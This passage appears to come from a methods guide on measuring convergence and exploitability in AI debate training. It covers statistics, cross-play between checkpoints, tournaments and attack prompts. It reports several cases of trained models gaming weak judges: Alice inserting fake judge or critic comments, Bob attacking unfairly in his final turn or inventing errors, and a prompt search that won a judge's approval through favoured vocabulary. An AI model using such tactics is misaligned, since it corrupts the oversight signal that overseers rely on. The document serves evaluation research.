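
To check whether one judge can replace another, the tester can have both vote on the same random sample of finished games. The sample must include games from every pairing in the comparison. The gap between the critics should be the same under both judges. Overall agreement is not enough, because two judges can agree on most games and still disagree about which critic is stronger.

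Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a classic correction for judge error. It was designed for human labels, but here the original judge's vote can take their place. Let q₁ be how often the cheap judge votes for Alice when the original does, and q₀ how often it votes for Bob when the original does. If the cheap judge gives Alice a win rate of p, the estimate of her original win rate is

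(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. If Alice wins 50% of the original judge's votes against the old critic, the low-compute judge gives her 60% of its votes, and the correction brings that back to 50%.

The cheap judge can misrank critics when its error rates differ between them. Suppose a new critic holds Alice to a 45% win rate under the original judge, but uses a style that the cheap judge finds less convincing. Against this critic, q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.6, so the cheap judge gives Alice about 65%. The new critic then looks five points worse than the old one, though it is really five points better. Correcting with the old critic's error rates puts Alice at 58%, which makes the new critic look eight points worse.

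Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. For one judge on biology questions, the formula's denominator, which measures judge quality, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the judge's error rates on one model's answers, the weaker model appeared to be ahead with high confidence. Trained exploiters are especially likely to cause this problem because they learn whatever persuades the original judge, which may not persuade another.

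An alternative that held up better in Fiedler's simulations starts from the original judge's average on the shared games and adjusts it:

estimate = original judge's average on shared games + λ × (cheap judge's average on the other games − cheap judge's average on shared games).

The tester chooses λ to make the variance small. This method also works directly with vote shares, provided each pairing has its own shared sample.

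The size of the shared sample limits how precise the result can be. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting a confidence interval narrower than ten points took about 200 labelled cases, even with unlimited votes from the judge that uses less compute. Verifying a gap of two points would take thousands of votes from the original judge, so swapping judges would save little compute. A swap also saves little when the players reason at length, because the games then use far more compute than the votes.

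### Repeated games on one question

Training logs look like a large free sample, but they usually contain several games (rollouts) on each question, and games on the same question tend to go the same way. If there are m games per question and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective number of games is the actual number divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With eight rollouts per question and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 4.5, so 800 games give about as much information as 178 games on separate questions. The example variances produce this correlation when each game has eight votes, because differences between questions then account for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.18. A tester who treats the 800 games as independent will report a standard error of 1.5 points instead of the correct 3.2.

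In their debate paper, Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87% probability that debate training reached a higher peak accuracy than training without a critic, but the calculation treats all answers to the same question as independent. They call their probabilities overconfident and say that a proper correction would first combine the answers to each question. The size of the correction depends on how correlated those answers are. If the effective sample were 4.5 times smaller, the same difference in accuracy would give a probability of about 92%, which is much weaker but still decent evidence.

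The remedy is to average the results of all the games on each question and compute the standard error from those averages. Clustered standard errors allow for correlation within any group of related games, such as games about the same document. Miller applied them to a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled.

When new questions require no extra resources, playing one game on each of 800 questions is better than playing eight games on each of 100. Repeats make sense when suitable questions are scarce. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

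### The same questions in every comparison

If two critics get different questions, one may get an easier set. Giving both the same questions lets the tester subtract their scores on each question, which largely cancels the effect of its difficulty. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) shows that the benefit comes only from the questions the two models share, so partly overlapping sets give only part of it.

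Miller's formula for the number of questions in a paired comparison is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + s_A² + s_B²) / δ²,

where ω² is the variance of the true difference between the two sides across questions, and s_A² and s_B² are the generation and vote noise left in each side's score. In the running example, suppose the two critics' expected results on each question have a correlation of 0.9. Then ω² is only 0.018. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,060 games per side with one vote each, compared with 1,570 without pairing. With three votes per game, it takes about 730.

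Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and usually found that, in paired comparisons, generating answers added more noise than choosing questions. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers therefore work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Either method alone lowered this to 8 points, and the two together lowered it to between 2 and 4.

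A tester comparing critics can also give them all the same solutions from Alice, which saves compute. An unlucky batch of solutions then shifts every critic's results, so much of the noise from Alice's generation cancels in the comparison.

Fixed questions can create false confidence. Wang points out that rerunning a test on the same questions never reveals question noise. Ten repeats may agree closely because the same 100 questions happen to favour one critic every time. The standard error still has to be calculated from the spread across questions.

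### Stopping early

A strong exploiter may show its advantage within a few dozen games, in which case playing hundreds more would waste money. But a tester who repeatedly runs an ordinary significance test and stops at the first significant result will get too many false alarms. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks by setting stricter stopping rules in advance. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis fits the results than another. Suppose the tester wants to know whether an exploiter wins 60% of its games or 50%. Each win adds ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, to the score, and each loss subtracts 0.223. The tester reports an exploit if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and gives up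 if it falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56.

This rule gives roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting an exploiter that wins 60% of games. It takes about 95 games on average if the exploiter wins 60%, and about 66 if it wins 50%. A one-sided test with a fixed number of games and the same error rates needs about 153 games. An exploiter that wins every game is detected after 16. The calculation assumes one vote per game and a new question each time, since correlated games would push the score to a limit too soon.

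Checking after every game is awkward when the games go through a discounted batch queue. It is simpler to run five equal batches and check after each one, using a threshold of about 1.6% instead of 5% to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

Early stopping makes the estimated win rate too high, because the test is more likely to end on a lucky streak. A tester who wants to know how large the exploit is, and not only whether it exists, should measure it in a fresh set of games.

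### Rescoring the best opponent

Choosing the best of many opponents causes a similar bias. Suppose a tester tries 20 attack prompts, plays 100 games with each, and every prompt has a true win rate of 50%. Each result has a standard error of five points, so the highest of the 20 will average about 59%. A tester who reports that figure as the strength of the attack will appear to have found a nine-point exploit when none exists.

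The bias remains when some prompts really are better than others. If their true win rates have a standard deviation of three points around 50%, the highest measured win rate will average about 61%, but the prompt that produced it will have a true win rate of only about 53%. Because most of that lead is luck, picking the highest of many noisy scores can push the supposed lower bound on exploitability above the true exploitability.

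Kenton and colleagues' comparison also has some of this bias. They picked the step at which each run's accuracy peaked, then estimated the peak accuracy from the same validation samples. They did this for both training methods, so much of the bias may cancel in the difference between them, but each estimated peak is probably a little too high.

The tester can remove this bias by using the first round only to choose an opponent, then scoring that opponent again in new games. The new games need new questions as well as new votes. If the judge only votes again on the old transcripts, the chosen opponent keeps any advantage it got from easy questions and lucky generations. The final estimate should leave out the first-round games, since averaging them in would bring back part of the bias.

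Rescoring takes little compute compared with the search. In the example, the first round takes 2,000 games, and 400 more for the winner would give a standard error of at most 2.5 points. The rescoring questions must also not be used in any training or prompt tuning that produced the opponent, or its score may reflect what it learned about those particular questions.

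## Training curves and cross-play between saved checkpoints

A finished training run contains many thousands of judged games. At every step, the software logs the players' rewards, the length of what they wrote and, usually, how far the model has moved from its starting behaviour. A tester can read these curves without running any new games. But every logged game is self-play, so improvements by the two players can cancel out, and a tester needs cross-play to detect them.

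### Reward, accuracy and the judge in Google DeepMind's runs

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of each run. They did four debate runs, three with different word limits for Bob and one with a different prompt. For comparison, they also did three runs without Bob, in which the judge read only Alice's solution, and one run in which an answer key set Alice's reward.

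They plotted Alice's reward, the share of her final answers that were correct, and a measure of how well the judge's verdicts tracked the truth, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

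The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a judge that is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those along with 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its MCC is only 0.40, and it is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for a judge that accepts everything.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked, then declined. She had learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. With Bob, her reward rose less, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45%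 of the gap between training without Bob and training with the answer key. Debate took longer to reach peak accuracy, partly because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

A developer with only the reward curves would have preferred the wrong runs, since reward rose most where the judge was failing. Without an answer key, the developer could not have calculated accuracy or the MCC. Some measurements that needed no extra compute did change as the judge failed. In the runs without Bob, the judge's written response shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. However, when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, its responses got shorter in every version of the game, including those where it held up best. Shrinking responses are a good reason to read some transcripts, but they don't identify the fault.

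A player's reward can flatten while the model still has unused ability. In the debate runs, Bob's reward levelled off fairly early, so Kenton and colleagues checked whether he had anything left to learn by training a Bob on solutions from a frozen Alice, using the answer key. He learned to classify the solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade.

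The curves also depend on which questions they come from. In runs on a fifth of the training problems, Alice's reward without Bob rose faster on those problems and, after an initial period, more slowly on held-out ones. A reward curve from training questions alone may flatten because the players have little left to learn from those questions, so the held-out curve is better to read.

### Rising accuracy alongside a failing judge

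Wells and colleagues, whose small-model debates supplied the cost figures used earlier, found a different combination of results. They trained on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, and the accuracy of Alice's proposals on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both of their debate formats ended up between a run with no critic and a run with an answer key, as they had hoped.

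In the longer format, the weaker judge's verdicts agreed with the truth much less often after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Bob had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language. He sometimes said in his first critique that the proposal looked correct, then attacked it in his final turn, when Alice could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, the same shift was slower and smaller. The plotted results come from a single random seed, so the exact timing may not mean much.

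Alice's accuracy is not her payoff, so its rise is no evidence that the game was near equilibrium. The growing number of rejections is evidence that it was not, because it means that Bob was still finding more effective ways to win. Had the trend continued until the judge rejected everything, the reward curves would have flattened even though Bob had completely defeated the judge.

Training would also have stalled at that point. If Alice lost all eight debates on a question outright, none of her attempts would score above the average for that question, so training would have nothing to reinforce. Her reward would then stay flat even if a better strategy existed. In the actual run, Alice was still getting more accurate, so training had evidently not reached this stage.

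### Curves that fluctuate without any learning

A jagged training curve is as easy to misread as a flat one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long stories. In this game, a prover splits a claim into subclaims, an estimator gives each one a probability of being true, and the prover picks one to split further. At the end, a stronger model acting as an oracle checks the last subclaim. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration to make its probabilities more accurate, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration.

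The Brier score is the squared difference between the estimator's probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. During training, the estimator's Brier score fluctuated, with only a hint of early improvement. Its accuracy stayed near 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative.

A curve can look like training that failed to converge even when no training is taking place. Guan and Hou also ran a control in which neither player's weights changed. They ran debates on 300 held-out questions and plotted the average Brier score for every three debates, and this curve fluctuated widely too. Without training, the fluctuations could only have come from differences between questions, random sampling and an inconsistent oracle. A few points showed a perfect score of zero because the estimator had failed to give a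 valid probability and there was nothing to score.

Averages over three debates are noisy. Suppose an estimator gives every subclaim an 80% chance of being true, and 60% of them are true. Each true subclaim scores 0.04 and each false one 0.64. With one subclaim per debate, the average over three debates can only be 0.04, 0.24, 0.44 or 0.64, so the curve will keep jumping between those values even though the estimator never changes.

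The prover's KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, was more informative. It stayed almost perfectly flat, which shows that the prover had barely begun to learn a strategy, let alone settled into one. Guan and Hou think that a frozen prover would have behaved about the same. They attribute the lack of learning to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient training can reach, and say that the problem is not just scale. The evidence for that is thin, because their largest model had 8 billion parameters and trained for 120 iterations, and they list model size and compute among their limitations.

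The control is worth copying because it uses so little compute. In Wells and colleagues' set-up, 20 points of 512 debates each between frozen players would cost about $26, not counting the judge. A tester could then see how much each curve moves when the players aren't learning, and compare the training curves with that movement.

### Google DeepMind's cross-play

Kenton and colleagues ran their cross-play on the debate run with a 100-word limit for Bob. They matched players from each checkpoint with each other and with opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in training. The results form a table of Alice's win rates, with her checkpoints as columns and Bob's as rows. Bob stays the same along a row, so any trend there comes from changes in Alice, and any trend down a column likewise comes from changes in Bob.

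Alice's win rate rose along the rows for roughly the first 40% of training, which means she was getting better against a fixed Bob. It decreased down the columns for roughly the first 25%, which means Bob was getting better against a fixed Alice. After that, neither pattern was consistent. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling and concluded that both players may have stopped improving. Alice's accuracy on held-out problems also levelled off about 40% of the way through training, which supports their conclusion.

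The early part of the result is convincing, since neither trend could have come from the opponent changing. The later part is harder to judge because Kenton and colleagues don't give the number of games per cell or any error bars for the cross-play. With one judge vote per game, the 95% confidence interval for a win rate near 50% would be about ten points either way with 100 games per cell, and about five with 400. A tester would see an inconsistent pattern if the players had stopped improving, but also if they were still improving by a point or two per checkpoint.

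### What a narrow band misses

Playing each checkpoint against opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in training fills only a narrow band along the diagonal of the cross-play table. Two invented examples show what can happen outside that band.

Suppose Alice and Bob each rotate through three styles of argument, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player whose style is one step ahead of the opponent's gets 60% of the votes, and two players at the same step split the votes evenly. Both players move one step between checkpoints. Alice's win rates are then:

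| | Alice 1 | Alice 2 | Alice 3 | Alice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob 1 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Bob 2 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Bob 3 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Bob 4 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Alice 4 plays exactly like Alice 1, so training has gone in a cycle. But every checkpoint beats the one before it, so a tester who played only neighbouring checkpoints against each other would see both players improving steadily throughout training. The cycle first becomes visible in games between checkpoints two apart, where Alice 3 gets only 40% against Bob 1.

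A strong cycle of this length would have produced steady gains between neighbouring checkpoints. Kenton and colleagues saw no such gains late in their run, so a strong cycle probably did not occur then. They did see gains early on, which a cycle could in principle have produced, but Alice's accuracy was rising over the same period, so real progress is the more likely explanation.

For the second example, suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, one every 5% of training. From 40% onward, each new Alice wins one percentage point more often than the last against any given Bob, and each new Bob improves by the same amount against any given Alice. The self-play win rate stays at 50%. When neighbouring checkpoints play each other, the newer player wins 51% of the time, but with 400 single-vote games per cell the standard error is 2.5 points, so the trend would not be detectable in any single one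 of these cells.

Averaging across the band helps a little. In the last 60% of training, the band has 12 cells where Alice is one checkpoint ahead and 12 where Bob is. Averaging their 9,600 games would detect the two-point difference only about half the time. By contrast, Alice 20 would get 62% against Bob 8, and Alice 8 would get 38% against Bob 20. Comparing those two cells would almost always detect the 24-point difference, with only 800 games. A slow cycle would also look like slow progress between neighbours, and only games between distant checkpoints could distinguish the two.

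Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss a cycle. If the players went through all three styles in exactly 5% of training, every checkpoint would come from the same point in the cycle, and every cell in the table would be 50%. This is unlikely, but a developer can guard against it without extra compute by saving checkpoints at uneven intervals.

### Which cells to play

The table below compares three designs for 20 checkpoints and 400 games per cell, at the prices Wells and colleagues paid. The last column adds eight separately priced votes from their weaker judge.

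| Design | Cells | Games | Debaters only | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Alice against every Bob | 400 | 160,000 | about $410 | about $950 |
| Narrow band | 58 | 23,200 | about $59 | about $138 |
| Final pair against every saved opponent | 39 | 15,600 | about $40 | about $93 |

The band consists of the 20 self-play cells on the diagonal and the 19 cells next to it on each side. Testing the final pair uses one row and one column of the full table. Bob 20 plays all 20 Alices and Alice 20 plays all 20 Bobs, with the match between them counted once.

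It takes less compute than the band and gives something the band cannot be relied on to give, a useful lower bound on how exploitable the final players are. The saved players simply take the place of the opponents Â and B̂ in the earlier inequality. In terms of true win rates,

highest u(Alice i, Bob 20) − lowest u(Alice 20, Bob j) ≤ NashConv(Alice 20, Bob 20).

In the three-style cycle, Alice 18 gets 60% against Bob 20, and Alice 20 gets 40% against Bob 18, so NashConv is at least 0.20. The band includes only Alice 19 and Bob 19 as alternatives to the final players. Both lose to their final opponents, so the band's lower bound on NashConv is zero.

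The same 39 cells can also show that training was unfinished. In the slow-drift example, no old opponent beats the final players, so the lower bound is zero. But Alice 20's win rate climbs steadily as her opponents get older, from 50% against Bob 20 to 62% against Bob 8. If the climb starts with the most recent opponents, the players were probably still improving when training ended.

The final row also directly tests for the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest players forget how to expose lies. If early Alices bluffed and later ones stopped, a Bob who had forgotten how to expose lies would do worse against the early Alices than against recent ones, but his games against Alice 19 would not show the loss.

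If all 39 true win rates were 50%, the measured gap between the two chosen pairings would still average about nine points with one vote per game, so both pairings need rescoring on new questions. Playing 1,600 new games in each would add about $8, excluding the cost of judging.

The full table contains 361 cells in which neither final player appears. These cells can show when a cycle began or whether an earlier checkpoint was more robust, but they add nothing to the lower bound for the final pair. They also make the full table more expensive than a full-length run to train one exploiter, which would cost at most $250 at the same prices. The exploiter trains to beat one final player and may find strategies that neither player ever used. An old checkpoint learned to beat the opponents of its own time and was not trained to beat the final players, so any success against them is incidental. If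 no old checkpoint wins, that is evidence against forgetting and cycling, but only weak evidence that the final players have no other weakness.

### Tournaments and ratings

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, matched every checkpoint in their tournament with every other. The debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about short stories, and a judge that could read only quoted passages of the story chose between them. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair debated each of the 433 questions twice, swapping sides. The starting model won 31% of its debates against the other checkpoints, and the fully trained model won 67%. The fully trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the starting model. These results show that training produced better debaters, but they are little evidence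 of whether the debaters could have improved further.

In a symmetric game like this, each checkpoint is a single player that can argue either side, so 20 checkpoints make 190 pairings instead of 400. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, cut the number further with a Swiss tournament, a format common in chess. They had 20 debaters, made from four language models with various ways of improving their arguments. After each round, software ranked the debaters by wins and paired each with the nearest one it had not yet played. A Swiss tournament with 20 players usually has five rounds, but they stopped after four because the ratings already looked representative. They therefore ran 40 matches, about a fifth of the 190 possible pairings. In each match, two debaters argued 291 questions twice, swapping sides, so the Swiss format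 saved roughly 87,000 debates.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses a Swiss tournament to rank debate strategies after each generation of an evolutionary search. In general, the number of matches among n players grows as n log n in a Swiss tournament and as n² in a round-robin tournament.

A Swiss tournament works best when the players have a clear order of strength and the tester roughly knows it at the start. Khan and colleagues based their initial order on smaller tournaments. They wrongly assumed that every GPT-4-Turbo debater would beat every Claude debater, though later rounds can correct such mistakes. For checkpoints, the obvious starting order is the order of training, so the first round would match neighbours and miss what the narrow band misses. The format also requires that any two players can play each other, so in a proposer-critic game the tester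 would have to rank the Alices and the Bobs separately and pair players across the two rankings.

Both Arnesen and colleagues and Khan and colleagues summarised their results with Elo ratings, which give each player a single number. A player with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A rating summarizes general skill well, but it cannot represent a cycle. If scissors is rated above paper and paper above rock, scissors must also be rated above rock, although rock beats scissors. When the three matchups are equally one-sided, the best fit gives all three equal ratings and predicts a 50% win chance in every match. A tester would also expect equal ratings from checkpoints that had converged.

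Fitting ratings only to games between neighbouring checkpoints is even more misleading. In the three-style example, each checkpoint scores 60% against the one before, which corresponds to a gain of 70 rating points. After 17 such gains, the formula predicts that Alice 18 would beat Bob 1 in 99.9% of games, but she would actually score 40%.

A tester can check the ratings by comparing the predicted and measured win rates for each pairing. If the checkpoints form a cycle, some of the differences will be much larger than noise would produce. The check works only if the tester has played some distant checkpoints against each other, since the ratings in this example fit the neighbouring pairs perfectly.

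### Using early results to choose later games

A tester can stop early in cells where the result is clear instead of playing the same number of games in every cell. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) adapts this idea from bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Its algorithm starts with a list of comparisons. In a proposer-critic game, each comparison is between two Alices playing the same Bob or two Bobs playing the same Alice. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each pairing's win rate and plays games only in pairings that belong to an unsettled comparison. A comparison is settled when its two intervals no longer overlap, and the algorithm stops when every comparison is settled.

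The result is a map of which changes would benefit each player, so unlike a rating, it can represent a cycle, such as rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

Twenty Alices and twenty Bobs give 7,600 comparisons, and settling them all takes many games. Under Rowland and colleagues' formula for playing equally often in every cell, being 90% sure of getting every comparison right would take about 7,700 games per cell, or 3.1 million in total, if every gap between win rates were at least five points. Adaptive sampling helps when many gaps are large, but the number of games it needs still grows roughly with one over the square of the smallest gap. If two win rates are exactly equal, the adaptive algorithm may never stop.

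In a convergence test, late checkpoints from a converged run should have nearly equal win rates, so without a limit the algorithm would use most of its games on differences too small to matter. Rowland and colleagues had a similar problem with ten agents that played simulated soccer. They set a limit of 100,000 games, and the versions with standard confidence intervals used all of them. With the strictest error settings, some versions used most of the games on very few pairings and got many of the others wrong. In tests on simple, randomly generated games, looser intervals needed about a tenth as many plays, and the error rate stayed reasonably low.

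A tester who only wants a lower bound can apply the idea to a much smaller problem, finding the strongest saved opponent for each final player. For example, the tester could play 100 games in each of the 39 cells, keep the five strongest opponents for each final player, and play 400 more games against each. This takes about 7,900 games instead of 15,600, but it risks dropping the best opponent too soon. If one old Alice would get 60% against the final Bob and the other 19 would get 50%, she would miss the top five about one time in ten.

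Another way to save games is to play only some of the cells and estimate the rest from them. This method, called low-rank matrix completion, is also used to predict a viewer's opinion of a film from other viewers' ratings. It assumes that a few underlying traits explain most of the table. A table with n rows and n columns has rank r if it takes r traits of each row player and r traits of each column player to reproduce it. Such a table contains only r(2n − r) independent numbers. The three-style cycle has rank 2 once 50% is subtracted from every cell, so a 20-by-20 table of this kind would contain 76 independent numbers instead of 400. A tester might play 150 randomly chosen cells, at a cost of about $153 before judging, and hold back a few to check the predictions.

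The played cells must be spread out so that every player meets several opponents from different stages of training. If the played cells all lay in the narrow band, the estimates for distant pairs would depend on long chains of noisy results. Evidence that completion works for this purpose is also limited. Rowland and colleagues tried it only in a preliminary analysis of two-player games with wins and losses, and left a fuller study for later.

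Completion is also likely to miss an unusual exploit. If one old Bob has a trick that works only against the final Alice, no pattern in the other cells will predict it. When completion predicts a strong opponent, the tester still has to play that pairing, because a predicted win rate doesn't give a lower bound on exploitability.

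## Prompted and sampled opponents in place of trained ones

A saved checkpoint was never trained to beat the final players, and training an exploiter can take as much compute as the original run. Prompted and sampled opponents attack the final player directly without any training. The tester can ask a model for its strongest attack, use software to improve the prompt, show the model past games, or sample many attacks and keep the one the judge scores highest. All four methods rely on abilities the model already has, but some search more of its possible behaviour than others.

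### Asking for the strongest attack

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, 2026) includes a typical attack prompt for programming problems. It instructs Bob only to argue that the solution is wrong, never to concede, and to give a concrete input on which the program fails. It also lists errors to look for, such as off-by-one mistakes and missed edge cases. At the small-model prices Wells and colleagues paid, 400 debates with a prompt like this would cost about $1, excluding judging.

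Prompting tests only the kinds of attack the tester thought to describe, and the model may carry them out badly. Training can lead to very different behaviour. Kenton and colleagues prompted players to mislead, then trained them with the usual rewards. One player, Alice, was prompted to give a wrong final answer. At first it did so clumsily, with conclusions that its own working didn't support and sometimes remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training it solved the problems despite the prompt, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the standard prompt.

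Training also overrode a prompt to be honest. The default prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, when he nitpicked in the same style as a Bob whose prompt asked for the strongest evidence against Alice. However, a Bob prompted to mislead a weak judge kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, probably because the judge kept believing them.

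The prompted Alice was a poor liar, so a judge that catches a prompted liar may still be fooled by a trained one. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild stress test. In a convergence test, a failed attack prompt mainly shows that the model can't beat the frozen player when asked to. It is weak evidence of what the same model would do after thousands of rewarded attempts.

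### Searching for a better prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation searches for better prompts instead of relying on the tester's guesses. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a simple prompt and tries it on a few tasks. A language model then reads the transcripts, scores and any written feedback, identifies what went wrong, and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on those tasks, the software tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. Later revisions start from any prompt that was best on at least one validation task, which keeps the search from settling too early on one approach.

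This method should suit debate when the judge explains its verdicts, because the search requires written feedback and a one-word verdict provides only a score.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on six tasks with Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
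| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five tasks and reached GRPO's best validation scores after 243 to 1,179 rollouts. This is good evidence that prompt search produces early gains faster, but weaker evidence about which method ends up ahead, because GRPO barely improved on HotpotQA and got slightly worse on IFBench. GRPO also had only 24,000 rollouts, fewer than half the number of debates in the $250 run. It won by six points on AIME, the task closest to the problems in Kenton and colleagues' debates, but that is only about two problems on a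 30-problem exam.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) is a later study that Agrawal also co-led, in which reinforcement learning ran until accuracy levelled off or for 1,500 steps. It reports that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from updating weights, and that alternating between the two worked best. On a hard version of HoVer, the fitted accuracy ceiling was 25.0% for the combination and 17.3% for reinforcement learning alone. A tester should therefore expect prompt search to find an exploit sooner and a long training run to find a stronger one.

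Prompt search may also improve scores without making the model much better at the underlying task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The winning prompt told the model to write only the final answer after its reasoning and to follow the answer key's conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals. With these rules, answers that had nearly matched the key now matched it. The result comes from one optimisation run, so another run might find a different prompt or a smaller gain.

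In an oversight game, a change of style can be an exploit. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had adopted vocabulary the judge favoured but was no more precise at identifying defects. That is a failure for someone who wants better defect reports, but in a measurement of exploitability it counts as a large gain in the judged payoff, and anyone can read the prompt to see how it works. Prompt search is least likely to find attacks that need a skill the model lacks, such as computing a difficult counterexample.

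A search with as many rollouts as GEPA used would cost between $5 and $18 at the small-model prices, plus the cost of the judge and the model that rewrites the prompts. Playing GRPO's 24,000 rollouts as training debates would cost about $117. A tester whose player is expensive to run can save more by optimising the prompt on a cheaper model. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

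### Learning from past games in the prompt

A model can also learn an attack from examples. The tester puts finished games and their verdicts in Bob's prompt, Bob works out what persuades the judge, and the tester adds his new games to the prompt for the next round. The search is limited to patterns Bob can spot in the games that fit in his context. He can't practise a skill over tens of thousands of attempts, and he loses everything he learned when the tester removes the examples.

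Wells and colleagues tried a version of this in preliminary experiments before they began training. The debaters reasoned openly about how to persuade the judge, but the researchers' informal impression was that this behaviour differed from what reinforcement learning would produce.

Examples also make every call more expensive. Twenty visible transcripts from their longer protocol total about 61,000 tokens. At their prices, reading these once costs $0.007, nearly three times as much as playing a whole debate. Caching lowers this cost because the examples stay the same between calls within a round.

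### What best-of-n can reach

In best-of-n, Bob gets no new instructions. He writes n critiques of the same solution, the judge scores each one, and the tester keeps the critique that leaves Alice with the lowest score. That critique counts as Bob's move, so best-of-n is itself a strategy, and its expected payoff gives a valid lower bound on exploitability.

A tester doesn't need new samples for every value of n. It is enough to draw a pool of N critiques once and rank them from 1 (worst for Bob) to N (best for Bob). Now imagine drawing n critiques from the pool, with repeats allowed. The chance that all n have rank r or lower is (r/N)^n, and the chance that all n have rank r − 1 or lower is ((r − 1)/N)^n. The critique of rank r is the best one drawn exactly when the first event happens and the second doesn't, so

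probability of selecting rank r = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The expected score for best-of-n is the sum of each critique's score multiplied by the probability that best-of-n selects it. With a pool of 50 critiques, a plain critic uses the best one 2% of the time. Best-of-10 uses it 18% of the time, and uses one of the best five 65% of the time.

The estimate gets noisier as n grows because it depends on fewer critiques. In a pool of 50, the weights give an effective sample size of about nine or ten critiques for best-of-10 and about five for best-of-20.

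Wahi gives a bound, due to Beirami and colleagues, on how far selection can move a model from its original behaviour. Measured by KL divergence, the shift is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

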